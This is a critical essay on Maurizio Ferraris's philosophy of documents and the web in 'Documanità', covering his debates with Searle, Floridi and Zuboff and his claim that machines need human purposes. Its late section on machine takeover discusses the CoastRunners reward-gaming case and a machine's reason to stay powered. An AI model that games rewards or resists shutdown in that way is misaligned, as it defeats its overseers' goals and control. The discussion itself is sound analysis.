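# Maurizio Ferraris's "Documanità" (2021) and the idea of doc-humanity

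## From a theory of documents to a book about the web, 2001 to 2021

*Documanità: filosofia del mondo nuovo* (2021) is a philosophical system in one volume by the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris. Its central claim is that the web is "the largest recording system that humankind has ever developed" (Ferraris, 2022, in the English translation, *Doc-Humanity*), though most people think of it as a means of communication. Everyday acts that used to vanish now leave a record, and Ferraris holds that the companies that collect these records have turned them into a new kind of capital. Machines are taking over the production of goods, but people remain indispensable, in his view, because only mortal beings with needs give the machines a purpose. He ends by proposing "webfare", a welfare system that the platforms would pay for.

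Ferraris is professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Turin and president of Labont, a research centre for ontology, the branch of philosophy that asks what kinds of things exist. He is also a leading figure of "new realism". *Isteresi ed esteriorizzazione dell'umano*, an interview about the book by Fossati-Levi and Ferraris, presents new realism as a reaction against postmodern hermeneutics, which holds, roughly, that there are only interpretations and no bare facts. Ferraris's *Manifesto of New Realism* (2012) started a long debate in Italy and abroad. Debts and marriages are an awkward case for a realist because they exist only because people do, yet a borrower cannot cancel a mortgage just by wishing to.

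### Documentality

Ferraris calls his theory of social objects documentality. *Documentality*, the English edition of a 2009 book, begins by dividing the world into natural objects such as mountains, ideal objects such as numbers, and social objects such as debts, marriages and money. Ferraris argues that a social object is an act that has been recorded, which his later writings express as the formula Object = Recorded Act.

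If someone is only thinking about lending a friend 100 euros, nothing social exists yet. Ferraris and Martino (2018), in *What is Documediality and why Traces, Documents and Archives are Normative*, make the same point about a promise that nobody has uttered, which is a private fantasy that no one can accuse the dreamer of breaking. When one friend hands over the money and the other undertakes to return it, the two perform a social act. The act takes about a minute, but the debt lasts until it is repaid months later, so something has to preserve it in between. For Ferraris this is a record, which can be a signed note, a line in a computer file, or the memory of the two friends. If both forgot and no paper survived, there would be no debt, but if the signed note later turned up, there would be one after all, whatever the friends remembered.

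The best-known rival account comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who holds that a physical thing X counts as a social thing Y in a context C. A slip of paper of a certain size and colour counts as a five-dollar bill in the United States because of collective intentionality, meaning that people jointly take it to be one. Ferraris (2018), in *Constitutive Rules*, objects that nobody has said clearly what this shared intention is or where to find it. Debts are also a problem for Searle's formula, since it is hard to point to the physical X that counts as owing 100 euros, whereas a ledger entry records a debt as easily as a credit. Payment by phone raises a similar problem. If the phone is the X, it has two prices at once, its shop price and the sum it can currently be used to spend.

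Ferraris also appeals to inflation. He argues that if money had its value because everyone believed in it, a state that printed more would make its people richer, but in fact they get poorer. This argument is weaker than the one about debts, because Searle's formula explains why a banknote is money at all and doesn't try to explain how much it will buy.

Searle could reply that a record is only a record for someone who can read it. Ferraris partly grants this. He writes that documents are enough to produce a social world, provided there are also beings like us, with sensibility and memory. But he adds that minds work on fixed forms of their own, which he calls "mental files", a borrowed term, so intentions also depend on recording. This stretches the word "document" a long way. Once a memory counts as a record, it is hard to imagine a social object without one, and the thesis comes close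 to saying that nothing social lasts unless something retains it. That is surely right, but it may not get rid of shared belief. Ferraris and Martino themselves write that social objects exist only to the extent that people think they exist, and Searle could agree.

### From the phone to the web

The idea of the trace is much older than the theory. In a conversation with Condello (2017), in *La documentalità e il web*, Ferraris said that he owed it to the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, and perhaps before that to Proust, and that his second book, in 1983, was already titled *Tracce* ("Traces"). Fossati Levi (2023), reviewing the Spanish edition of *Documanità*, traces how the key word changed in the later works, from "text" in the late 1980s to "writing", "document", "inscription" and "trace". Ferraris made Derrida's most notorious slogan, that nothing exists beyond the text, compatible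 with realism by limiting it to the social world. The essay *Documentality*, subtitled *Or why nothing social exists beyond the text*, argues that theslogan is plainly false of physical and ideal things but true of social ones.

Ferraris traces his philosophical interest in the mobile phone to a walk with Derrida along the seafront of Syracuse in 2001. In *De la documentalidad a la documanidad*, a preface of March 2022 to the Spanish edition of *Documentalità*, he recalls that Derrida pointed out the phone's philosophical importance to him, though he then regarded it as a vulgar and intrusive status symbol. This is Ferraris's own account, written two decades later, but *Jacques Derrida e la tentazione di Siracusa* (Rigotti, 2019) confirms at least that Derrida visited Syracuse that year. It describes the lecture he gave there on 18 January, when the city made him an honorary citizen.

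The first result was *Dove sei? Ontologia del telefonino* (2005), published in English as *Where Are You?* (Ferraris 2014). It treats the phone as a device for writing more than for talking, and social reality as a mass of inscribed acts. The jacket carried the forecast that the mobile phone would absorb all our papers. By contrast, a few months earlier Ferraris's colleague G. Marrone had published a book whose title means "Once upon a time there was the mobile phone", on the grounds that a device everybody was already talking about had peaked and could only decline.

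Ferraris takes the outcome as confirmation of his theory, and it partly is. He based his prediction on the view that people need to keep and produce records even more than they need to chat, which has held up well. The outcome supports him less in his dispute with Searle, whose followers could have made the same prediction without giving up any of their own views.

*Documentalità* (2009) turned an observation about one device into a general account of law, money and institutions, centred on the formula. At that stage the web was an illustration of the theory. Ferraris holds that recording is as old as society, and in *Collective intentionality or documentality?* (2015) he still describes computers, tablets and smartphones as having brought exponential growth in something that was there from the start.

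In the second half of the 2010s, Ferraris came to think that the growth had produced something different in kind, which he named "documediality". Condello reports that by 2017 he was about to inaugurate a chair devoted to it in Paris. In *From Capital to Documediality*, Ferraris (2020) explains documediality as an alliance between the power of documents to constitute social things and the power of media to mobilise people. The "documedia revolution" is the change that came when the two met. Ferraris and Martino place it about fifteen years before they wrote, so around 2003, well after the invention of the web.

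Ferraris and Martino argue that both documents and the media had changed. Documents used to be rare, and people made them on purpose. Ferraris and Martino distinguish strong documents, such as wills, which follow rules laid down by a society, from weak ones, such as the fingerprint a murderer leaves unintentionally and the police later use as evidence. They count the traces people unknowingly leave when browsing the web as strong documents, because these arrive already written and coded. By Fossati Levi's account, the 2021 book classes such data as weak documents again. The media had changed because radio, which Hitler knew how to use, had one speaker and many listeners, while on the web everyone who receives can also send.

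Ferraris and Martino fit this into a history with three epochs. Manufacturing capitalism produced commodities through labour; the age of mass communication produced spectacles and depended on consumerism; the age of recording produces social objects through "mobilisation", the constant and mostly unpaid activity of people online. All three processes occur in every epoch, and only their relative weight changes. *Documanità* revises this scheme by placing consumption, which marked the middle epoch in the 2018 version, at the centre of the newest one.

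One reason the web would confirm a theory about wills and banknotes is technical. With analogue equipment, communication comes first and recording follows, if at all, so keeping a telephone call required a separate tape recorder. Digital equipment has to encode a message before sending it, and encoding is already recording. The telephone, once the emblem of fleeting talk, thus became an archive. Ferraris also gave Condello a more ambitious answer, that technology does not alienate human beings from their nature but reveals what was there before. On this view, rites, myths and the marking of territory were recordings too, and the web has only made the role of recording too large to overlook.

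His numbers for this growth warrant some caution. The prologue to *Doc-Humanity* repeats the claim that 90 per cent of all stored documents date from the last two years, but the footnote cites a news item from May 2013. Ferraris calls the figure hard to prove and "intuitively reasonable". That is fair enough, since his argument depends only on a very large increase, which nobody disputes.

Ferraris observes that during the pandemic lockdowns people gave up offices, trains and aperitifs, and that the one thing they could not give up was producing documents, whether for work, for school or to keep in touch. He thinks the year of the pandemic probably yielded more documents than all previous history, although a naive observer would have expected paperwork to be the first thing to go when lives were at stake. This is striking evidence that records can stand in for much of social life, and few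 people would have believed it in 2009. But producing documents was not the only thing people could not give up. Nurses and delivery riders kept working in person, and without them people at home could not have spent their days making documents. Ferraris acknowledges that distance damaged the parts of social life that depend on bodily presence.

### The book and its sixteen chapters

Laterza published *Documanità*, which runs to more than 400 pages, in March 2021. Mohr Siebeck in Tübingen published Sarah De Sanctis's English translation in 2022, in a series co-edited by the German philosopher Markus Gabriel, and Alianza published a Spanish edition in Madrid in 2023. Ferraris calls the book the culmination of exactly twenty years of research, counting from the walk in Syracuse. Reviewers differ on what is new in it. Persichetti and Santalucia (2021), who are critical of much of the book, see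 the capitalisation of traces as the leap from *Documentalità*. Fossati Levi points to hysteresis, the persistence of effects after their causes have ended, which replaces inscription as the basic concept. The two ideas are connected, because traces can accumulate only if they persist.

Ferraris wanted to revive the philosophical system, a form he says has been out of use for two centuries, and he gave the book a regular structure. It has four parts, each with a question as its subtitle. Each part has four chapters, which cover ontology, technology, epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and teleology (the theory of ends and purposes), in that order. Each chapter has four subdivisions.

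| Part | Ontology | Technology | Epistemology | Teleology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revolution: what is the web? | Hysteresis | A Copernican revolution | The mystery of the commodity form | The mystery of labour |
| 2. Revelation: who are we? | Responsiveness | Prosthesis | Capital | Value |
| 3. Speculation: where do we come from? | Recording | Iteration | Alteration | Interruption |
| 4. Transvaluation: where are we going? | Deconstruction | Documedia surplus value | The struggle for recognition | Webfare |

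The third row, which explains the rest, lists the four functions of hysteresis: recording, iteration, alteration and interruption. Something leaves a record, the record allows repetition, repetition sometimes deviates and produces something new, and eventually the process stops, as a life does. Each of the four parts corresponds to one of these functions, the first to recording and the last to interruption.

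Some of the boxes fit better than others. Surplus value, an economic notion, does not obviously belong under technology. Ferraris puts it there because he regards technology in general as competence without understanding. People can use a device perfectly well with no idea how it works, and platforms can gain from their users' activity because the users do not see what it produces. Capital comes under epistemology because he regards it as a condition for the growth of knowledge as well as of wealth. He recommends reading from beginning to end, but also lets readers go down a column, follow a diagonal or jump about like a knight in chess, and he suggests that an analytic philosopher looking for conceptual shortcomings might read only the third chapter of part three.

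Ferraris contrasts the "doc-humanity" of his title with "prod-humanity", his term for the humanity that toils in fields and workshops, as it did throughout the industrial age and for the ten thousand years before it. Doc-humanity is a humanity whose greatest function is to produce documents about itself. He divides these into minor documents, which are the data that people's online activity leaves behind, and major documents, which are spiritual and cultural products. A phone's log of someone's movements and a novel therefore both count as documents.

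Ferraris is inconsistent about how far the change has gone. In the prologue to *Doc-Humanity*, he acknowledges that prod-humanity "is still with us" and that doc-humanity is only on the rise. A few pages later, he writes that machines alone already produce goods, and that humans are left only to generate documents about who they are, what they want and what they know or think they know. The first version is easier to defend, and it agrees with his claim that the jobs of delivery workers and of people who do small paid tasks to train artificial intelligence will disappear but have not done so yet.

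## The 2021 argument: how recorded behaviour becomes capital

If people's main economic function is to produce documents about themselves, somebody must have a use for those documents. Ferraris starts his account of that use with the fact that digital equipment records before it communicates, which turned the telephone into an archive. Before that change, people spent billions of hours listening to radio and watching television, and Ferraris observes that only faint memories of this remain. Broadcasters often did not keep the programmes, and the BBC went on wiping its archives until 1978. Now, when someone watches a video online, the platform keeps the time and date, the viewer's comments, the names of the people who received the link, and how many times the viewer came back. Hardly anyone produces this metadata, or data about other data, on purpose.

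Ferraris cites large figures here, including 23 billion connected devices and 2.5 quintillion bytes of traces. Like the 90 per cent figure, they are only illustrations. The volume of data is also a poor guide to its value, since one holiday video takes up more bytes than a lifetime of typed search queries.

### Hysteresis

Ferraris calls his basic principle "hysteresis", though he admits he could have called it "recording". The term is used in the natural sciences and comes from the Greek for "after". The standard example is iron that stays magnetic after the magnet is removed, an effect that hard disks depend on. Ferraris's own examples are more everyday. Washing is still dry after the sun has set, and the straw that breaks the camel's back is no heavier than the others but lands on top of them.

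A chipped flint shows the first two of the four functions. Someone in the Stone Age worked hard once to give a stone a sharp edge. The edge lasted (recording), so its maker could scrape with it repeatedly with less effort (iteration). A smartphone that keeps track of its owner's most frequent contacts saves effort in the same way. Ferraris calls this storing of past effort for later use "capitalisation", and in this sense capital has existed for as long as tools have.

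A clumsy blow that happened to leave a better edge would be an alteration, and so would a mistyped name that brought up a forgotten friend. Interruption explains why anyone makes the effort. The flint-maker wanted to save work because strength and time were limited. The phone has no such reason of its own, and the book's second main argument depends on this difference.

Ferraris extends hysteresis even to gluons, the particles that bind the contents of an atomic nucleus. Hysteresis explains how an act can still be worth something later, but a principle that covers gluons and laundry as well as search histories can't by itself explain why search histories became valuable in the last twenty years. That also depends on how cheap recording has become and who gets to keep the record.

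### What happens to a free search

Ferraris compares a free web search with an old-fashioned telephone call. The caller paid the telephone company, which was often a monopoly and so usually charged too much, and the transaction ended with the call. When someone now searches for a pharmacy that is open late, the platform provides an address and receives the query, the hour, the day, and the user's location and identity. It has already received more data than it gave out.

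The platform then keeps these records as its own. Ferraris calls this "primary accumulation", echoing Marx's account of how the first capitalists acquired their capital. Next, the platform compares the records with billions from other users. One late-night search for a pharmacy is worth next to nothing, but a few million can show which districts lack a night pharmacy and what else the people who need one tend to buy. From such comparisons the platform builds profiles, which it can sell or use to automate tasks or get goods to the people likely to want them. Ferraris thinks the gains are far greater than those from any stock market investment, because the platform got the data for free. This leaves out the cost of the data centres and engineers that make the records worth more to the platform than to the user.

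The chapter on surplus value in *Documanità* covers proprietary, capitalisable and monetisable documents in turn. These labels fit the stages of the search. The log is proprietary once the platform has kept it. It becomes capitalisable when comparison with other logs makes it useful for profiling or automation, and monetisable when somebody will pay for the result. A user cannot reach the later stages alone. In *Web tolemaico e web copernicano*, Ferraris (2021) remarks that none of us could pay for a coffee with the data from our own phone.

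"Proprietary" is a loose word here. Pezzano (2020), in *M. Ferraris, Documanità. Filosofia del mondo nuovo*, a review in a journal issue dated the year before the book, points out that users give away things they don't know they have, such as how bright the room is. Strictly speaking, they don't have this data at all, because it exists only once a device records it. Pezzano concludes that a trace can belong both to the person who leaves it and to the one who collects it. That is a reason to share the proceeds, though a platform could argue that it made the record itself. European law is also less one-sided than talk of ownership suggests, since Ferraris (2025) himself notes in *Il treno nascosto dei dati* that Europeans have a legal right to request their data from the platforms.

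In Marx, surplus value is the value workers produce beyond their wages. Documedia surplus value is what platforms gain from users' records beyond the cost of the free services they provide. On this account, the exchange looks fair because a user who looks up a pharmacy sees its address but not the record of the search. Ferraris raises two objections. Users may be getting a good bargain, since nobody used to expect free libraries and music collections, and automation may already have repaid them through lower prices. He replies that even if both points are true, the web would have no point without human needs.

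I don't think this reply would satisfy an economist, who would say that a bakery also has no point without hungry people, but that this doesn't mean the bakery owes them money.

The article does not establish that there is a surplus, because it does not compare what the platforms earn from records with what the services cost. The big platforms' profits make a surplus likely, but some of those profits may come from market power, as the old telephone company's did.

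Ferraris contrasts documedia capital with two older kinds. Industrial capital produced goods and alienation in noisy factories. Financial capital produced wealth and adrenalin, with a little noise on the stock exchange. Documedia capital produces documents, keeps people busy and makes no noise. The comparison of noise is a joke, but it reflects the fact that people produce these documents without clocking in to a job. A more solid difference is that a platform can use the same record any number of times without using it up, and each use tends to generate more records, whereas a mill owner has to buy cotton and wears out looms. Documedia capital also doesn't depend on one branch of activity, since people leave records when they shop, flirt or are bored. Ferraris adds that it is richer than financial capital, but the prologue to *Doc-Humanity* offers no evidence for this.

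### The dispute with Luciano Floridi

Ferraris contributed the article on the two webs to a symposium on *Pensare l'infosfera* (2020), a book by the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi describes the digital world as an "infosphere", an environment made of information. Ferraris calls this picture Ptolemaic, after the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre, because it puts human thoughts at the centre of the web. In this picture, people have information, fix it in documents and then act on it. Ferraris's own "Copernican" picture puts what people do at the centre. They act first, the web turns their acts into documents, and the documents become information only for someone with the means to interpret them.

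Ferraris distinguishes three spheres, one inside another. The infosphere is a small part of the docusphere, the mass of records of human acts, and the docusphere rests on the biosphere, the world of living beings with needs. He compares the web to a book in Hungarian. Someone who knows no Hungarian can say only that it is a book, and most users are similarly unable to read the records of their own behaviour, while the platforms can.

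He also thinks the term "infosphere" is too flattering to us. The inventors of the web had an academy of scholars in mind, but the web became a bazaar, an arena and a red-light cinema. Much of what people find there is false, and Ferraris thinks false information is not information, just as a false diamond is not a diamond.

Floridi's own texts are harder to attack than this suggests. Floridi (2009), in *The Information Society and Its Philosophy*, equates history with the information age because prehistory is the time before recording systems. He writes that information technologies at first served mainly to record, then also to communicate, especially after Gutenberg, and then also to process information, especially after Turing. A passage from *The Fourth Revolution*, quoted in Altronovecento's *L'ideologia dell'infosfera*, gives a similar three-stage scheme. In it, prehistoric societies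 had no such technologies, historical societies used them to record and transmit information, and present societies depend on technologies that above all process it, more and more autonomously. Floridi's "life cycle" of information includes collecting, storing, monitoring and forecasting, so a search log falls within it. The two are close even on truth, since Floridi (2018), in *Semantic Capital*, likewise reserves "information", in the factual sense, for content that is true.

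Much of the disagreement between Ferraris and Floridi is therefore about the word "information". Ferraris partly concedes this when he says that information in the technical sense comes close to recording, and that he worries readers will hear the everyday sense. But the two also disagree about what is new. Floridi describes a fourth revolution, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, each of whom displaced humanity from a position it thought it held. He argues that people are now slowly accepting that they are "inforgs", informational organisms not dramatically different from clever artefacts. Ferraris answers that whoever first carved a bone to track the phases of the moon already knew that an external memory is more reliable than a mind. His own series consists of changes in recording, from writing to the bound book, movable type and the web.

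The Hungarian book supports Floridi at least as much as Ferraris. A platform differs from its users partly because it holds the records, but also because it has the computing power to make sense of them. The late-night search became valuable only through comparison, which is a form of processing. Ferraris is right that people overlooked recording, and comparison depends on it, but records would not make anyone rich if they were never analysed.

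They also differ about capital. Floridi defines semantic capital as any content that enhances someone's power to give meaning to something and make sense of it, including poems, customs, a mother tongue and beliefs about Santa Claus. He deliberately separates it from economic capital and considers it tunnel vision to measure every kind of capital in money. Ferraris instead sees one continuous process running from the first tools through writing and money to the web. The two ideas seem to describe different things, because a favourite poem can matter a great deal to someone without earning any money, while a record of someone's search for a pharmacy gives no meaning to their life. Ferraris has the stronger argument on politics. He complains that Floridi discusses problems such as privacy, hacking and online trust but not the value that users create without pay.

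The symposium appeared in Favara and Miglio's *Digital Identities, Digital Ways of Living* (2021), a journal issue with an introduction and three other papers on Floridi, but no reply from him. It is unclear whether he has answered Ferraris elsewhere.

### Is this surveillance capitalism?

The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff popularised the phrase "surveillance capitalism" for business that collects data on people's behaviour to predict it and sell the predictions. In *Documanità*, Ferraris rejects the phrase as the first "dystopian" misunderstanding of the web, although the business it describes sounds a lot like his own account of the free search. He argues that capitalists want our money and have no interest in our ideas, and that we matter to them as a general type to profile, not as individuals to watch.

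Ferraris still holds this view in his article of December 2025, a reply to a newspaper editorial, where he argues that surveillance is not surveillance if no punishment or reward follows. He says the platforms leave us so free that they would let us starve. He contrasts them with China, which in his view redistributes wealth to its citizens but controls them.

In *Maurizio Ferraris*, a review of the book, Persichetti and Santalucia (2021) doubt that ideas can be separated from the habits and styles of consumption that platforms profile. They mention opinion mining, the automatic extraction of people's views from their posts, which serves politics as well as marketing, and city cameras that can single out a person without identifying them by name. Biometric data are their strongest case, because medicine is moving towards treatment fitted to the individual, and companies that provide it want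 to know about specific individuals.

The evidence supports the reviewers, and some of it comes from Ferraris. In his 2022 preface, he writes that profiling finds correlations between consumption and political leanings, though he adds that these concern types rather than individuals. In the article on Floridi, he grants that the data could also serve ideological inquisition but denies that this is their main purpose. The distinction between types and individuals is also hard to maintain in practice. Pezzano imagines someone who walks past an ice-cream shop and then sees an advertisement for it on their phone. The platform may have used a type to predict who likes ice cream, but it still had to locate that person's phone in that street.

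Ferraris is probably right about the motive. A company that sells advertising rarely cares how its users vote, except when a political campaign is paying. But Zuboff's phrase already assumes a commercial motive, so pointing to one does not refute it. His 2025 definition of surveillance is also too narrow, since it implies that a secret police file on someone is not surveillance until an official acts on it. Persichetti and Santalucia also overreach in places, as when they write that platforms know what will happen to Mr Rossi's health before he does but cite no case of it.

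### Generative AI and the value of ideas

Ferraris claims that the web mainly collects behaviour, and that artificial intelligence is "the great archive of the human comedy". He wrote this before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Chatbots like ChatGPT learn largely from books, articles, forum posts and computer code, which people wrote deliberately and mostly to communicate. A complete log of everyone's clicks and movements would not teach a machine to write an essay. Much of the training material belongs to what Ferraris calls the infosphere, the part of the web he describes as the tip of the iceberg.

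Ferraris (2023) comes nearest to an answer in *Webfare*, a manifesto that mentions ChatGPT. He distinguishes "semantic" data, which people produce deliberately, from "syntactic" data, the automatic record of what they do and above all of what they consume. He writes that there is far more syntactic data, and that the profits from profiling have helped to make consumption more valuable than production. That may be true of advertising, but language models have learned mostly from semantic data. Even machine translation, his favourite example of automation, fits his claim badly. He credits its progress to an enormous archive that people keep adding to, but the core of such an archive is sentences that people wrote and others translated.

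A defender of Ferraris could point out that he counts novels and other cultural works as "major documents", so a library of human writing is still part of the docusphere. Developers also gathered much of this writing without paying for it and used it for a purpose its authors never had in mind, much as platforms do with search logs. A model learns to continue patterns in text whether or not the text is true, which fits Ferraris's view that computers succeed by repeating what they do not need to understand. Developers also draw on people's behaviour later, when they adjust a model according to which answers people prefer. But they now also train models by setting them problems with checkable answers and rewarding success, and the new data in this training come from the machine's own attempts.

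The broad thesis, that recordings have become a form of capital, still holds. The narrower one, that behaviour counts for more than ideas, is true of profiling but not of language models. Ferraris's December 2025 article still refers to the data that humanity produces without separating recorded behaviour from recorded ideas. The difference matters for paying people for their data, because it is often possible to identify who wrote a book used to train a model, while nobody can tell which of a billion searches improved a profile.

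## The 2021 argument: why machines still need humans

The second main argument of *Documanità* is that machines will still need people even after they have taken over all production, because a machine has no use for anything it makes. The argument begins with an account of what kind of animal a human being is.

### The misfit animal

Following Nietzsche and the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, Ferraris concludes that humans are distinguished by a lack, which they make up for with tools. He calls the human being a "misfit animal". Humans have no claws, horns, fur or shell, and their brains are not the largest, even relative to body size. Fossati Levi (2023) points out that some whales and dolphins have greater overall brain capacity, and that an ant's brain can make up about 15 per cent of its body mass.

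His main example, in the interview by Fossati-Levi and Ferraris, is upright posture. Standing up freed the hands for making things and the mouth for talking, so people can shell peas and chat at the same time. But a mother on two legs cannot carry a pregnancy until the child is mature, so human babies are born unfinished, whereas a kitten is more or less complete at birth. Old people also need a stick to walk. Great apes use sticks too, to knock down fruit, but then leave them under the tree, while a human who has taken the trouble to prepare a good stick keeps it.

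Ferraris calls this condition "responsiveness", meaning that an organism is systematically connected to tools. It doesn't depend on superior intelligence. Nobody can write or light a fire underwater, but he thinks dolphins might have become responsive if they had left the water, and that two of them might now be discussing why humans never made progress. In another article, he places humans halfway between the animal and the automaton, with the advantage of an animal nature over machines and of technology over other animals.

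Ferraris calls the opposite view, that human beings were complete in a state of nature until technology and society spoiled them, the "Rousseau syndrome". He sees it as a secular version of the doctrine that God made man in his own image. Unlike the secular version, the Bible explains why people had to start using tools, through the expulsion from Eden. If there was never a purer human for technology to corrupt, a new technology such as the web can only reveal what people were already like.

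Persichetti and Santalucia (2021) call this poor fit with nature a presumption, and there is some evidence to support their doubt. Our ancestors' jaws and teeth shrank when they were already cutting up food with stone tools, so some of what humans lack may be a result of having tools. Ferraris partly allows for this, since he holds that each new tool meets one need and creates others, as the mobile phone created a need to stay connected. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on whether the lack or the tool came first. It requires only that people have needs and meet them with technology, which hardly anyone would deny.

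Ferraris sees technology as "competence without comprehension," an idea he takes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who applied it to both evolution and computers. People can learn to ride a bicycle before studying the physics that keeps it upright, and they can buy a coffee while holding a completely mistaken theory of economics. Ferraris considers even "six times six is thirty-six" a rhyme learned at school and hardly a thought. Much of human intelligence is therefore already mechanical, and he is not surprised that machines do that part better.

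### From death to purpose

The central argument has five steps.

1. Organisms must keep their metabolism supplied, and they die once and for all.
2. Only what has an end can have ends. A being with limited time has to choose, and so it has purposes.
3. Machines do not die and need nothing. A machine that stops can start again.
4. Any purpose a machine has must therefore come from a living being, usually a human one.
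5. Consumption satisfies a need, so no machine can do it in our place, and production without consumption would be pointless.

The second step is a play on words in both Italian and English, since *la fine* is the end of a life and *il fine* is an aim.

Ferraris supports the argument mostly with examples. A computer with a low battery just switches off, without suffering or fighting another computer for power. A person without food eventually dies, unlike a car without fuel. In the prologue to *Doc-Humanity*, Ferraris asks readers to imagine an intensive care unit in a world without humans. The ventilators would work as well as before, but there would be no reason to keep them running. He can also imagine a machine that produces symphonies, but not one that enjoys them. The symphony example extends the argument beyond food and air, because Ferraris counts desire, luxury and culture as forms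 of consumption that also grow out of organic need.

He also distinguishes two kinds of purpose. An organism has an internal purpose, which is to stay alive, and a pen has an external one, which is to write. Humans have both, because tools and institutions give them aims they would never have in a forest. Ferraris likes to illustrate this by imagining Rousseau's natural man hoping to become an associate professor when there are no universities. Such aims can fail, which is why humans can ask what the point of it all is. In *L'animale interdisciplinare*, Ferraris (2023) says that a computer cannot ask this any more than a knife can, because its program determines what it is for.

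Machines also need people as a source of data about what having a body is like. Ferraris told his interviewer that computers had moved closer to the body, from the desk to the laptop, the phone and then devices worn on the skin. He expects virtual reality to go further, and suspects that a company offering a free view of Saturn mainly wants to record how humans react. Even if machines came to depend less on human data, as they already do when they train on their own attempts, Ferraris would still say that they had no purpose without us.

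### Does having ends require mortality?

The second step conflates need with death. Hunger gives an animal a reason to act today whether or not it will eventually die. Homer's gods are immortal, yet readers easily understand why they feast, take sides and sulk. Conversely, engineers could build a machine with only one copy of its program and a timer to erase it, but few people would think the machine minded being erased.

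Ferraris's best defence is the argument from urgency. Someone with unlimited time could put off every choice, and he holds that political action and irrevocable decisions would be inconceivable for immortal beings. Death adds weight to human choices, but an immortal could still lose an opportunity for ever, for example by missing a friend's wedding.

The argument would be stronger if it rested on feeling. Machines would then have no ends of their own because nothing matters to them, which the example of the low battery already suggests. But Ferraris would need a reason to think that no machine could ever feel anything, and his main reason is that machines are not organisms. That may be enough to rule out feeling in a laptop, but to rule it out in every machine anyone might build, he would need an account of what makes feeling possible. The fact that machines don't die doesn't provide one.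 His inability to imagine a machine enjoying a symphony is weak support, since many people once found it just as hard to imagine a machine composing one.

The fifth step is safer, but partly because of how Ferraris defines consumption. He says that mechanisms consume only in a metaphorical or derivative sense, and he excludes wild animals because they are outside the economy. On this definition, nobody could automate consumption. But not everything that is bought is consumed in this sense. The owners of a data centre buy enormous amounts of electricity and computer chips that no person eats or enjoys. Ferraris can rightly answer that somebody must eventually want what the data centre produces, but that could be a few very rich people. The argument shows that production would be pointless without any humans, but not that it needs all of them.

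### Could an automaton seize power?

Ferraris agrees that artificial intelligence was invented to take away people's jobs, and he welcomes this because nobody misses working in the mines or on the assembly line. He also accepts that machines think better than we do and says they have done so since the abacus, though an abacus does not think when nobody is using it.

Ferraris denies that machines could ever take over. In his article on the two webs, he writes that a gorilla might seize power but an automaton never could, because it carries out decisions already taken. He thinks people fear a takeover because they picture artificial intelligence as a human mind with human ambitions, like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thinks Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are based on the same mistaken idea that robots could have human intentions.

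Ferraris is right that being clever doesn't make a machine ambitious. But a system with no ends of its own can still pursue the ends people give it, perhaps in ways nobody chose. A computer will not fight for a battery out of fear of being switched off, but a machine with a long job has a reason to stay powered until it finishes. In *Media hermeneutics*, Fossati Levi follows Ferraris in classing artificial intelligence as a means, yet grants that its abilities make it look far from harmless.

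Ferraris's own theory makes a takeover harder to rule out. He argues that the aim of artificial intelligence is to automate processes, not to achieve understanding or what comes with it, including purposes and a will to power. But he also holds that human beings built their societies largely by acting first and understanding later, if at all. If people could create money and states without understanding them, it is unclear why a machine would need understanding to gain control of a state. Dennett is also an awkward ally for Ferraris, because he thought it legitimate to attribute goals to a system, such as a chess computer, whenever that was the best way to predict its behaviour. A chess computer can beat its opponent even if the goal of winning is not really its own.

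*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. The researchers rewarded it for points and expected it to earn them by racing. Instead it steered the boat in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared, and on average it scored higher than human players. This is compatible with the claim that machines get their purposes from people, since people had chosen points as the goal. But it counts against the claim that an automaton only carries out decisions already taken, because nobody had decided that the boat should ignore the race. The example tells us little about how likely machines are to seize power, but Ferraris's "never" depends on that second claim.

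### Masters of the machines?

Ferraris argues that people are the masters of technology but mistake themselves for its slaves. For him, our real master is nature, as Covid-19 showed, and we give machines a purpose because we die. He presents this as a revival of Hegel's dialectic of master and servant, but the comparison does not help his case. Hegel's master only consumes what the servant makes and so comes to depend on him, while the servant gains a kind of independence through work. A humanity that only consumed would be dependent in the same way as the master. Ferraris could reply that a machine, unlike a servant, will never discover its own strength, but the people who own the machines might discover theirs.

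The patient in Ferraris's example of an intensive care unit is the whole purpose of the ward, but probably has less power than anyone else in it. Cotton mill workers could put pressure on the owner by going on strike. Consumers can boycott a brand or leave a platform, but they cannot stop eating, as Ferraris insists. Someone who has needs but no money has no power over a company.

Ferraris's best reply is that these complaints are about people. Someone facing a gun is a slave to the person holding it, not to the gun, and it would be odd to think that the daggers intended to kill Caesar. He believes that talk of being governed by algorithms gives an excuse to both those who command and those who obey. Humans can be slaves to other humans, and he says their first duty is then to free themselves through political action and philosophical understanding.

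This reply is convincing about responsibility. A company that runs a program should answer for what the program does, even if no employee chose how it would do its task. But the reply also involves conceding that being the purpose of production does not in itself give people any power over the owners. At most it gives them a claim, which Ferraris wants to secure by having consumption recognised as labour.

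Persichetti and Santalucia object that Ferraris treats technology as politically neutral, which they think it never is. They write that a suitably programmed microprocessor can put its user under someone else's direction, which a club does not necessarily do. People now carry devices that they cannot program and that influence what they do. Platforms also keep users coming back with points, prizes and rankings, techniques that the reviewers trace to psychologists' work on conditioning.

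The gun example does not quite fit such cases. A gunsmith has no control over a gun once it is sold, but a company can change how a phone works after the sale without involving the owner. Ferraris could still insist that the user is subject to the company and not to the phone, and the reviewers could agree. He also does not think that tools leave people unchanged, since he says that the web pushes us to act. But a phone keeps working as its maker decided even when nobody from the company is present, so it is harder to know whom to resist than when someone is pointing a gun.

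### Ferraris on artificial intelligence since 2023

In *Documanità*, Ferraris described intelligence as the part of a human being that a mechanism can imitate, because it consists in recording, calculating and repeating. In *Intelligence as a human life form*, Ferraris (2024) argues that artificial intelligence is a tool like many others that have long served human aims, and is neither new nor true intelligence. Much of this apparent reversal comes from a change in what he means by "intelligence", which used to be the mechanical part of us and now belongs to a form of life. In the interview, he takes a position somewhere in between, that natural intelligence contains a lot of artificial intelligence, while artificial intelligence contains nothing else.

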